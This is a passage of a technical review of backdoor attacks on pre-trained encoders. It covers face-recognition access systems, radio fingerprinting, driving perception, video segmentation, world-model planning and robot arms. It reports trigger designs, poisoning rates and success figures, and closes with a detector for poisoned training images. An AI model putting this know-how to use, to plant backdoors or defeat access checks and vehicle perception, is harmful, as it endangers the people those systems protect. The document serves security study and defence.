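In an access system, the attacker or an accomplice supplies the input. They can wear the trigger in front of a camera or transmit it from their own radio, choose the moment, retry if it fails and take the trigger away with them. By contrast, an attacker who wants to change a diagnosis must alter someone else's slide, and one who wants a vehicle to misread a sign must leave a sticker on public property. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives the example of a person whose makeup, hat or glasses make a compromised face-recognition system mistake them for the victim. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, studied triggers such as green sunglasses and a red hat.

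At a staffed gate, the trigger must not look odd to a guard, and the attacker can't alter the camera's image file. Faint digital triggers are better suited to online identity checks, where applicants upload their own photographs.

### Chosen identities and mere errors

Many backdoor studies use a classifier with a fixed class for each known person. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, point out that practical systems are commonly open-set, meaning that they handle people who were not in the training data. Such a system stores a feature vector, the template, when a person enrols. If someone later claims to be person $u$, the system accepts the new image $x$ when

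$$\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\, t_u) \geq \delta$$

where $t_u$ is the template of $u$ and $\delta$ is a threshold. The user trains no head, so a backdoor in the encoder affects this comparison directly. To enter as $u$, an impostor with the trigger $e$ needs

$$\mathrm{sim}(f'(x \oplus e),\, t_u) \geq \delta$$

Merely causing an error is much easier, but the system will still reject an impostor if the trigger moves their feature vector to a place where it resembles nobody's template. This error helps only someone who wants to avoid recognition, such as a person on a watch list, and covering the face might work just as well.

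A classifier with fixed classes is easier for an impostor to get past, because it labels every input as an enrolled person unless it can reject strangers. A random error could then open a door that all enrolled people may use. If the impostor must first claim an identity, however, a random label among ten people matches the claim only one time in ten.

In principle, an attacker could target one person with a BadEncoder-style attack by using that person's photograph as the reference input. Faces carrying the trigger would then get feature vectors close to the victim's template. The attacker would have to choose the victim before releasing the encoder.

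### FIDA and self-supervised face encoders

*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in encoders trained on unlabelled face images. The attacker is a provider or third party who has a clean encoder, a collection of face images and ten reference pictures of the target attribute. The paper describes this attacker as knowing nothing about the user's tasks, but, as with *DSBA*, choosing the reference pictures involves a guess about those tasks.

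The trigger is thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard, which software draws on each face to fit the eyes, mouth and other landmarks it finds. The loss serves the same three purposes as BadEncoder's and adds a term that makes the backdoor harder for some checks to detect. In the main experiments, the researchers used the eyebrow trigger and SimCLR encoders. They froze the altered encoder and trained a small neural network on top of it for each of three tasks.

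| Pre-training images | Task | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI_CROP | Race, 5 classes | 76.29% | 76.92% | 99.82% |
| WIKI_CROP | Emotion, 7 classes | 66.23% | 66.72% | 99.10% |
| WIKI_CROP | Age, 7 groups | 63.56% | 62.33% | 99.87% |
| FairFace | Race, 5 classes | 79.73% | 76.46% | 99.41% |
| FairFace | Emotion, 7 classes | 71.47% | 65.48% | 97.47% |
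| FairFace | Age, 7 groups | 65.73% | 65.12% | 99.29% |

The success rates remain high when faces already in the target class are excluded. On the race task with WIKI_CROP, where the target was "White", the trigger succeeded on 99.62% of faces whose true label was not "White". The loss of accuracy varies more. With FairFace, the emotion classifier lost about six percentage points, which a user with a clean encoder for comparison would notice.

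A simpler version of the attack without the extra loss term succeeded 99.58% of the time in race classification with FairFace but never produced the target emotion. Chen and colleagues don't explain the failure. The emotion classifier may have given the reference faces a different label, as happened with two of the truck photographs in the BadEncoder experiments.

None of the three tasks is identity verification. Age estimation comes closest to access control, since a shop or website might use it to keep minors out. But a classifier that puts fewer than two-thirds of faces in the right age group is a poor basis for doing so.

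The closest experiment to an identity check was a search of VGGFace2, a large collection of faces labelled by person. The encoder ranked a gallery of pictures by similarity to a query face, and the attack succeeded if the top results included someone from a target group. With the trigger, a member of that group ranked first in 55.83% of searches using the backdoored encoder and 11.67% using the clean one. A member appeared in the top five in 93.50% and 48.67% of searches, respectively. The experiment did not test whether an impostor could pass as a chosen person, because a match to any member of the group counted as a success and there was no acceptance threshold. On ordinary queries, the clean encoder ranked the right person first only 50.88% of the time and the backdoored encoder 43.88%, so neither was fit for checking identities.

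Chen's group drew every trigger digitally and has not tested real makeup or glasses. Heavy blur and JPEG compression, which many cameras apply, substantially reduced the attack's success. The group also warns that glasses, beards and heavy eyebrows occur naturally, so some people could activate the backdoor by accident, but it has not measured how often this would happen. In an access system, accidental matches might expose the backdoor before the attacker used it.

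### Tests that match one person with another

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested identity matching. Their face encoders were trained with supervision, on pictures labelled by person, so the results don't show what a user would inherit from a self-supervised encoder. Identity matching compares feature vectors the same way with either kind of encoder.

The researchers tried to make one trigger match many ordinary enrolled people. Triggered faces matched other people's untriggered pictures in at most 15.2% of comparisons. That would still be a serious failure in an access system, since the researchers judge ordinary performance at false-match rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. However, the highest rates came from the encoders that had trained least well, which a buyer might reject anyway.

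Geometry suggests why this attack is hard. A good face encoder gives different people very different vectors. Suppose that the templates $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are all at right angles to one another. For any feature vector $v$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{sim}(v,\, t_i)^2 \leq 1$$

so $v$ can reach the threshold $\delta$ with at most $1/\delta^2$ of them. With a threshold of 0.5, it can match four people, however many have enrolled. Real templates are not exactly at right angles, but an encoder that let one vector match everyone would have to bring the templates closer together, and it would then confuse ordinary people too.

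An attacker who tampers only with an encoder must choose a feature vector without knowing which template the system will compare it with. A backdoor in a network that receives both pictures at once avoids this limit. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), Guo and colleagues trained such a network to output "same person" whenever one of the two pictures showed a particular individual, who could then impersonate any enrolled user. The attacker controlled the whole verification network and its training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and that the network was 94% accurate on ordinary pairs.

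The attack that worked in Le Roux and colleagues' tests requires an insider. The insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears it can enter as the insider. In the notation above, the impostor needs only

$$\mathrm{sim}(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x_{\text{insider}} \oplus e)) \geq \delta$$

The attacker can meet this requirement by making the encoder map all triggered faces to any single region. In tests of the encoder alone, matching succeeded up to 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed. The attacker impersonates a chosen person who has agreed to it. Supervised enrolment in which people are asked to remove glasses and hats would stop many wearable versions of the attack.

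An attacker may not need a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues tested a printed mask pattern, designed as an adversarial example, on untampered encoders. When an insider enrolled while wearing the mask and an impostor wore it later, the attack got through the full system about as often as their backdoors with patch triggers.

### Recognising radio devices

Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the traces that small imperfections in its analogue circuits leave in the signal. A network can use these traces to check whether a transmission comes from an authorised device. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked self-supervised encoders for this task in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues extended the work in *Unveiling the Threat*.

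The attacker in BadEncoder needs a picture of the target class. For radio devices, this would be a recording from one of the victim's devices, which an outsider may not have. Zhao and colleagues therefore use an attack that needs no target class. The attacker prepares eight triggers, each a short burst of faint noise, and alters the encoder so that each trigger produces its own arbitrary feature vector. The vectors point in different directions, and the attacker hopes that the victim's trained classifier will assign them to different devices. NeuBA uses the same idea on images.

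The attacker also needs some signals to train on, despite the term "data-free" in the paper's title. Unlabelled recordings from other devices are enough, because the encoder maps signals from different datasets to the same general region of feature space. In the experiments, the attacker's recordings were a fifth of the size of the pre-training data. They came from different devices and conditions than the victim's data but apparently from the same group of public collections, so the attack might be harder against a victim with unusual equipment.

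The tests covered two Wi-Fi standards, 802.11a and 802.11g, and LoRa, a long-range, low-power protocol for small connected devices. The encoders were all self-supervised: some used SimCLR or the related TS-TCC, and others were versions of BERT and MAE, which learn by filling in hidden parts of the input. The table gives the results for BERT on unprocessed signals. The error rate is the share of triggered signals that the classifier assigned to any wrong device. The last column shows how many different devices the eight triggers led to.

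| Dataset | Devices | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Error rate with trigger | Devices reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE, Wi-Fi | 16 | 92.64% | 89.08% | 92.79% | 7 |
| WiSig, Wi-Fi | 130 | 94.44% | 94.88% | 96.76% | 8 |
| CORES, Wi-Fi | 58 | 99.53% | 99.59% | 94.06% | 6 |
| NetSTAR, LoRa | 10 | 96.74% | 96.03% | 84.52% | 6 |
| The group's own, LoRa | 10 | 63.63% | 69.63% | 90.52% | 4 |

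Across all encoders and datasets, the error rate ranged from 72.81% to 98.81%. The tampering caused most of these errors, since the same kind of trigger reduced an untampered classifier's accuracy by less than six percentage points on every dataset.

Zhao's group note that with ten devices, an error rate of 90% is what random guessing would produce, and treat this as a complete breakdown. But a trigger that sent every signal to one fixed device would produce the same rate. If each of $n$ devices contributes equally many signals, one signal in $n$ really does come from that device, so the error rate is

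$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

or 90% for ten devices. These cases differ greatly for an impostor. Random labels would mainly lock out legitimate devices, whereas a fixed label would let the attacker appear as the same device every time. The number of devices reached suggests that different triggers do tend to lead to different devices, but the published measures don't show how consistently each one does so.

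Even with consistent triggers, the attacker can't choose the device in advance. An attacker who can see how the system responds could try all eight triggers to learn which identities they produce. A particular device has a 60% chance of being among those reached if the triggers reach six of ten devices, and about a 6% chance if they reach eight of 130.

The tests also used signals from enrolled devices, whereas an impostor's radio would normally be new to the classifier. With the trigger added, the impostor's signal would probably still get much the same feature vector as a triggered signal from an enrolled device, because the backdoor largely overrides the rest of the input. The classifier would then label it as an enrolled device. A system that rejects vectors unlike those of any enrolled device might reject the signal, because the attacker chose the vectors without seeing any of those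 devices.

Retraining part of the encoder left the error rate high in most tests. Distillation, which trains the encoder to imitate a cleaned copy, had mixed results. On BERT, it reduced the error rate from 94.06% to 10.61% for CORES but only from 84.52% to 83.47% for NetSTAR.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded five LoRa devices at three positions in an office. The attack worked at all three but was weaker at the position closest to the receiver, where the signal was clearest. The researchers appear to have added the triggers to the recordings afterwards. A real attacker would have to transmit the trigger in time with the right part of the signal, and walls and distance would distort it.

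### Liveness checks and second factors

A liveness check is meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph, a video or a mask. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls it the most important part of a face-recognition system, because fooling the matching step is useless if the liveness check rejects the input. But an attacker who wears the trigger is a live person and should pass the check.

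In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, an untampered liveness check let only about 20% of live faces with a patch trigger through to the face encoder. The researchers added the patches digitally, which may have made the pictures look fake, so real glasses used as a trigger might pass more often. In one system, a wave pattern over the whole face passed 79.4% of the time, but it would be much harder to wear.

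To measure what remains of an attack after every step, they multiply three rates,

$$\text{survival rate} = D \times L \times M$$

where $D$ measures how well the system detects triggered faces, $L$ is the share of detected faces that pass the liveness check, and $M$ is the share of the remaining pairs of different people that match. For backdoored encoders in that system, the best survival rate was 71.3%, with the wave pattern. The formula counts the liveness check once, although both the insider and the impostor have to pass it. This is reasonable if the insider can keep trying until enrolment succeeds.

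The liveness check can also carry the backdoor. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes such an attack, and in Le Roux's tests, backdoored liveness checks accepted 99.9% to 100% of fake faces with the trigger. This could let an outsider pass as a chosen employee, which the face encoder's backdoor did not. The outsider could hold up a photograph of the employee with the trigger on it, and an untampered face encoder might then correctly recognise the employee. The survival rates don't measure this case, because they compare two people who both carry the trigger. These liveness checks learned from labelled pictures, so it is untested whether one built on a tampered self-supervised encoder would inherit such a backdoor. The attacker could at least easily guess the target class, since every liveness check has a class for live faces.

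A second factor, such as a card or a PIN, limits who can use the backdoor but doesn't remove it. An outsider who can pass as a chosen employee would also have to steal that employee's card. A second factor gives less protection when an insider helps, because the insider can lend the card and reveal the PIN. For radio devices, the second factor can be a secret cryptographic key. An impostor who uses the trigger to match a legitimate device's fingerprint can't get in without the key, but an attacker who can add the trigger to that device's signal could still lock it out.

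## Encoders used in driving perception

A vehicle's software has to find objects in a whole street scene, not just classify cropped traffic signs. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and a segmentation model marks its exact pixels. Developers often build both on a pre-trained encoder, so a backdoor in the encoder could in principle affect them too.

### Why a whole-image backdoor fails in a detector

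*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2023; published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025) tested seven existing backdoors, including Gu et al.'s 2017 method, in image classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. In all but one set-up, the classifiers assigned the target class to more than 96% of triggered images. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a detector on top of it. They counted an attack as successful if the detector drew a box around the trigger and labelled it as the target class, usually "banana". Success rates fell to between 0% and 9.37%.

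Liu's group give two reasons. First, a detector's head relies on different features from a classifier's, so it may not respond to a trigger that the encoder learned to recognise through features specific to classification. Second, the older attacks paste the trigger onto ordinary photographs during training, so the encoder learns to respond to the trigger and its surroundings together. A classifier uses the whole image, which includes both, but a detector processes one region at a time, and the region around the trigger leaves out most of the surroundings.

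The group's own attack, Pre-trained Trojan, addresses both problems. Its trigger has the surface texture of the target class, which detectors and classifiers can both use, and the encoder learns it on a plain background instead of a photograph. An experiment supports the second explanation. When the same textured trigger was pasted onto photographs during training, the attack on ImageNet detection succeeded only 20.35% of the time, compared with 88.20% for the full method.

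### Detection, segmentation and 3D detection

The encoders in the table were frozen, except possibly those in the 3D detectors. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. Ranges cover four target classes: banana, umbrella, orange and zebra.

| Pre-trained encoder | User's task | Average precision, clean encoder | Average precision, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
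|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Detection, ImageNet | 54.76 | 53.72 | 88.20% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Detection, COCO | 49.38 | 49.45 to 49.77 | 86.64% to 99.00% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Segmentation, COCO | 52.81 | 50.85 to 51.18 | 88.90% to 99.60% |
| ViTAEv2-B, a larger classifier | Detection, COCO | 54.60 | 50.10 | 52.90% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SimCLR) | Detection, COCO | 46.63 | 51.23 | 37.60% |
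| DLA34, trained with labels | 3D detection, KITTI | 15.56 | 12.93 | 11.86% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 3D detection, KITTI | 24.10 | 19.10 | 10.40% |

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and KITTI is a set of recorded drives. The KITTI precision figures are for the easiest objects.

The highest success rates all come from encoders trained with labels. Liu and colleagues ran one experiment on a self-supervised encoder, Google's SimCLR network, and the success rate was 37.60%. They say a backdoor is harder to plant without labels. In the same test, BadEncoder succeeded on only 0.40% of images when the user built a detector, compared with 73.71% when the user built a classifier.

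Even the 37.60% may overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The attacker used ordinary images to keep the encoder useful while tampering with it, and the paper's notation suggests that these were a 1% sample of the user's own training set. A real attacker could have such a sample if the user relied on a public dataset like COCO, but not if the user was a carmaker with its own recordings.

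The textured trigger may also work without any tampering. The paper lists a 100% classification success rate for the untampered ViTAEv2-B, which is either a misprint or a sign that the network already classifies the trigger as a banana. In detection, the untampered network's success rate was 0.70%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 52.90%.

The 3D experiments are the closest to driving. A 3D detector estimates where each object is in space, and the two that Liu's group tested use only camera images. With "car" as the target class, about one triggered test in nine or ten produced a false car, compared with none for the clean encoders. Average precision fell by about a fifth in one detector and a sixth in the other, which a developer with a clean encoder for comparison would probably notice. The group illustrates the attack with triggers on walls and road signs, but the KITTI dataset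 consists of existing recordings, so they must have added the triggers to the image files.

Users who retrain the encoder are better protected. When Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder's later layers on clean images, the attack's success rate on ImageNet detection fell from 88.20% to below 20%. They conclude that full fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. Poison-then-Hide survived full fine-tuning in tumour detection, but Jin's group tested it only on classifiers.

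All of these attacks make a detector report something that isn't there. A falsely detected car could make a vehicle brake for no reason, and another driver might hit it from behind. Hiding a real pedestrian would be more dangerous, but Liu's group did not test that.

### Making an object disappear from a video

In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues attacked SAM2 and four related models, which outline an object and follow it through a video. The user indicates the object with a prompt, which can be a point on it, a box around it or a mask covering its exact shape. The attacks aimed to make the object disappear, and succeeded on a frame if the model returned an empty outline.

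BadNets, the 2017 method from Gu's group, almost completely failed against SAM2. On DAVIS, a set of 150 short videos, it succeeded on 3.5% of triggered frames with point prompts and on none with box or mask prompts. An untampered SAM2 already returned an empty outline for 2.1% of triggered frames with point prompts, so the poisoning added little. Three other established methods had success rates of at most 4.0%.

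Zhang's group looked for the cause in the encoder's gradients, the directions in which training examples would change the network's weights. They computed the cosine similarity between the gradient for a clean frame and the gradient for the same frame with the trigger. With the 2017 method, the average was 0.285, and fewer than 5% of pairs were negative. Clean and triggered frames therefore tended to change the weights in similar ways, and the encoder never learned to tell them apart. Attention maps, which show the parts of a frame that most influence the encoder's output, supported this explanation. They were almost identical with and without the trigger and centred on the real object.

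The explanation is plausible but not proven. A cosine of 0.285 is an angle of about 73 degrees, which is weaker than the close alignment Zhang and colleagues describe, although two unrelated gradients in a network this large would be almost exactly at right angles. The measurements can't show whether the similar gradients caused the failure or merely accompanied it. The prompt probably matters too, because it gives the model the object's location regardless of what the encoder extracts from the frame.

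The adapted attack, BadVSFM, first alters the encoder so that triggered frames get the feature vectors of an image the attacker chose, much as in BadEncoder. It then trains the decoder, which draws the outline, to return an empty one for those vectors. The average gradient cosine was −0.214, and attention shifted to the trigger. The table shows the results on DAVIS with a solid-colour patch as the trigger. Overlap measures how well the model's outlines match the true ones on clean videos, with 1 as a perfect match.

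| Model | Overlap, point prompt | Success, point | Overlap, box prompt | Success, box | Success, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered SAM2 | 0.642 | 2.1% | 0.902 | 0% | 0% |
| 2017 method | 0.425 | 3.5% | 0.781 | 0% | 0% |
| BadVSFM, encoder only | 0.389 | 94.4% | 0.726 | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| BadVSFM, decoder only | 0.512 | 3.9% | 0.784 | 0% | 0% |
| BadVSFM, both | 0.556 | 93.0% | 0.852 | 92.2% | 48.3% |

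Most of the attack's effect comes from the encoder, since altering it alone hid the object in over 94% of frames with a point or box prompt. But the model with only its encoder altered outlined objects in clean videos badly, and the attacker had to retrain the decoder to repair some of the damage. BadVSFM is therefore an attack by someone who publishes a complete segmentation model. A user who took only the encoder and trained a new decoder might repair the accuracy without removing the backdoor, but the experiments don't cover this.

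With a different patch trigger, the success rate for mask prompts rose to 66.1%, still well below the rates for points and boxes. Zhang's group attributes the gap to the mask, which gives the model the object's true shape in the first frame. In a vehicle, another component would have to supply the prompt instead of a person, and the attack's success might depend on how precise that prompt was.

After fine-tuning on clean videos, using a tenth of the original data, the attack still hid objects in 97.8% of frames with a point and 98.4% with a box. This was a mild test because the videos came from the collection the attacker had used. Adapting the model to street scenes might change it more. Every test frame also contained the trigger. In one set of tests, the trigger was a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball, and success rates were above 91%, but software had inserted these objects into the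 frames.

### Tracking an object over several frames

Missing an object in one frame rarely matters in a vehicle, because a tracker combines detections over time. The tracker typically starts tracking an object after the detector finds it in $H$ consecutive frames and drops it after $R$ consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much tracking protects a car. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier adversarial attacks, filmed them from the road and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and vehicle controls. The strongest pattern had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone. The simulated car still stopped at the line in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

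Part of the explanation is that 71.2% overstates the pattern's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, from 4 to 45 metres. In five of those bands, the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either, and its average miss rate without the pattern works out at 66.4%. The attacks also failed at the distances that matter for stopping. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres another detector still found its patterned sign in 90.4% of frames.

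The tracker's rules make this worse for the attacker. If each frame is missed independently with probability $p$, the chance that the next $R$ frames are all missed is

$$p^R$$

Baidu's driving system, Apollo, uses $R = 6$. With $p = 0.71$, the chance is about 13%, and with the more cautious $R = 40$ from a research paper, it is about one in a million. Creating a false object can be easier, since the tracker needs only a short run of detections at some point during the approach. If $H = 4$ and the car sees the trigger for three seconds at 20 frames a second, the 37.60% per-frame success rate for the SimCLR encoder would give about a 53% chance of four detections in a row. The 11.86% rate from 3D detection would give about 1%. Consecutive frames look alike, so real successes and failures would come in longer runs than this calculation assumes. Liu and colleagues did not test their attack on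 video.

An attacker who takes the whole system into account succeeds much more often. Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake. The car then drove through the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. With patterned T-shirts, it hit the pedestrian in about 82% of runs, compared with 47% for the original shirt design. These attacks used adversarial examples against untampered detectors, so they show that misperception can cause an accident, but not that a backdoored encoder would.

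### Planning on the basis of a false prediction

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, come closest to following an inherited backdoor from perception to a driving decision. They attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next moments of a street scene from the frames so far. It turns video into a sequence of tokens $q_1, q_2, \dots$, and training lowers

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(q_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_{i-1})$$

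where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The video supplies the right answer, so this training is self-supervised. A developer then freezes the world model and trains a separate action module on its features to plan the car's path.

The attacker can only add clips to the videos a developer uses to fine-tune the world model. In each poisoned clip, an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet appears in the first four frames, but the next four are the original recording, which has no rider. The model learns to predict that such a rider will vanish. The action module learns only from clean driving records, but when such a rider appears, it receives features that describe a clear road and plans to drive on.

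With 5% of the training clips poisoned (about 1,400), the rider was missing from the predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. In 90.3%, the action module selected "keep going" when the correct action was to slow down, yield or stop. Both errors occurred in 86.2%. Shuai and colleagues report that the model's predictions and planned paths on ordinary clips were comparable to those of a clean model. However, 5% is a far larger share of the training data than the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis needed for captioned images.

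The rider who triggers the backdoor is also its potential victim. Any rider dressed this way could activate it, so an attacker would not have to place anything on the road, but ordinary road tests might also reveal the backdoor. The researchers inserted the riders into recorded video, and for the figures above, the trigger appeared in all four observed frames. They measured success only by the planned path and did not count collisions. The car's movement also did not change what the camera saw next.

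### Which links have been tested?

| Study | What the attacker changes | Several frames | Several kinds of sensor | Tracking | Planning | Vehicle movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pre-trained encoder | No | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole segmentation model | Yes | No | Of one prompted object | No | No |
| Shuai and colleagues | World model's training videos | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
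| Wang and colleagues | Appearance of a sign or shirt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In simulation |

None of these studies combined a camera with radar or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A picture on a wall might make the camera system detect a car that isn't there, but the lidar would still measure a flat wall. A rider the camera system missed would still reflect the laser. How much this protects the vehicle depends on how its software resolves the disagreement and whether the attacker has also tampered with the other sensor's encoder.

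False data can mislead lidar perception. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack on vehicles that share lidar data, using a simulator in which the victim's car reacted to every frame. The false data caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads and slowed the car by 11.7 km/h on average. In 4 of 10 other cases, the car braked late for a stopped vehicle. The attack did not use a backdoor, but the results confirm that perception errors can affect how a car moves.

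*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes attacks that aim for a specific failure by causing a specific error from attacks that cause any error and leave the outcome to chance. A backdoored encoder can be used for the first kind of attack only if the backdoor's effect survives every later step in the driving system. An attacker could avoid some of those steps by tampering with the driving policy itself, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), where the trigger is how other cars move. A developer who trained a new policy on clean data would not inherit that backdoor.

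### Backdoors that reach physical machines

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a test on a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle. The vehicle's camera data showed that it recognised the trigger object in 8 of 10 attacks, but this count does not measure how dangerous the vehicle's next actions were. The backdoor came through a language model.

Experiments with robot arms provide more direct evidence that a backdoor in a base model can survive adaptation and affect physical actions. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (February 2026), Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted backdoors in base models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a user would. By their measure, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time in one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% of the time on a real arm, where an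 earlier method succeeded 36.6% of the time.

The attack counted as successful if the robot failed at its task while the trigger, such as a blue mug, was in view, whether or not the attacker chose what the robot did instead. The real arm was unreliable even without the trigger. It completed about 28% of its tasks without the trigger and about 5% with it.

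## What has been found in public datasets and on model hubs

The backdoors described so far are all ones that researchers planted in their own copies of datasets and models. Outside these experiments, investigators have found an accidental backdoor in a public dataset and many malicious files on model hubs, websites where people publish models for others to download.

### The birthday-cake backdoor

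Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), the dataset Carlini and Terzis used for their poisoning experiments. They trained a CLIP-style encoder on it without adding any poison, ranked the images by how isolated their feature vectors were, and inspected the top-ranked images by hand. Several of these were similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Such pictures appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset.

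Nobody seems to have added the birthday-cake pictures as an attack. They repeat nearly the same image-caption pairing hundreds of times, so the details they share become a strong cue for that caption, as a planted patch would. Carlini and Terzis's attack worked with fewer than half as many pairs, but its captions were unrelated to the photographs, whereas the birthday-cake captions match their pictures.

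To test whether the encoder had learned a trigger, the group searched for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that would turn any image $x$ into

$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where $m$ is 0 the image stays as it was. The search brings the feature vector of $x'$ close to that of the birthday-cake caption and penalises large masks. When the researchers added the resulting pattern to ImageNet test images, it succeeded 92.38% of the time in zero-shot classification. They repeated the search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and the pattern for that model succeeded 98.92% of the time.

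The search might produce an adversarial example for any caption, so Huang's group also ran it with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Two attempts succeeded 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The comparison is biased towards the cake because that search began with a real picture of a birthday cake covering the whole image, while the shark searches began with random values. The group also doesn't report how much of the image the final patterns cover, which matters because an image mostly hidden by a cake ought to match a caption about a cake. Trying the cake pattern on an encoder trained without the 798 pictures would have been a stronger test.

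The link to the public model is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Huang and colleagues counted the cake pictures only in CC3M, but OpenCLIP trained that model on CC12M, a larger dataset that probably contains similar pictures.

This backdoor poses little danger to a traffic-sign reader. Its target is a caption about cakes, and the group tested only zero-shot classifiers, not heads trained on labelled images. But it shows that a public dataset can contain more than enough repeated pairs to create a strong response, and that an encoder trained on such data can be released without anyone noticing the backdoor.

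In the same inspection, the group found pictures that read "this image is no longer available". The websites had replaced the original photographs, but the dataset still listed the old captions. The group could download only 2.3 million of the roughly three million pairs because the other links had expired. The content behind a dataset's links therefore does change after publication, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues warned that an attacker could exploit this.

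### Finding poisoned images by their isolation

The ranking that led to the birthday cakes comes from a detector for deliberately poisoned images. Poisoned images share a trigger, so training moves their feature vectors into a region of their own, away from clean images. In a small random sample of the dataset, a poisoned image will usually have few or no other poisoned images near it. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 images in a sample of 1,024 are all clean is

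$$0.9999^{1023} \approx 90\%$$

The nearest neighbours of the poisoned image are then clean images, and they are far away.

The developer first trains an encoder on the suspect data, then takes random batches of 2,048 pairs and measures distances between feature vectors. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues tested, the simplified local outlier factor, is

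$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

They set $k$ to 16. If an ordinary image and its neighbours are each 0.3 away from their sixteenth-nearest neighbour, the image scores 1. An image that is 0.9 away from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, while its neighbours are only 0.3 away from theirs, scores 3 and is a candidate for removal. A variant called DAO, which also allows for differences in the local geometry of the data, gave similar results.

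The table shows SLOF's results on CC3M with two encoder designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The ranking score is the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show the share of clean images a developer would have to discard to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Poisoned images | Ranking score, ResNet-50 | Ranking score, ViT | Clean images lost, ResNet-50 | Clean images lost, ViT |
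|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, false captions | 99.86% | 96.42% | 0.25% | 22.91% |
| Visible patch, true captions | 97.10% | 71.48% | 11.23% | 79.08% |
| Colour filter | 99.61% | 97.71% | 0.27% | 12.77% |
| Slight warping | 99.85% | 96.59% | 0.30% | 22.06% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.74% | 86.16% | 4.36% | 56.07% |
| Targeted poisoning without a trigger | 99.96% | 98.51% | 0.06% | 5.72% |

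The detector works much better with ResNet-50. The group suggests cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains. The hardest case to detect is a patch on images whose captions already name the target class, which resembles the image-only attack of Saha and colleagues. In this case, the detector's ranking scores were only about 89% to 90% on CC12M and another large dataset.

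When poisoning is rare, even a detector with an excellent ranking score flags far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 2.3 million pairs include about 230 poisoned ones. Catching 95% of them with the best settings for the visible patch would also remove about 5,750 clean pairs, or 26 for each poisoned pair caught. The detector is still useful because a developer can do without those clean pairs. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new encoder on the rest, success rates fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. The colour filter still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the attack using three triggers with different targets succeeded 15.0% of the time. For the visible patch, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. These encoders are very weak, so it is uncertain how much accuracy a good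 one would lose.

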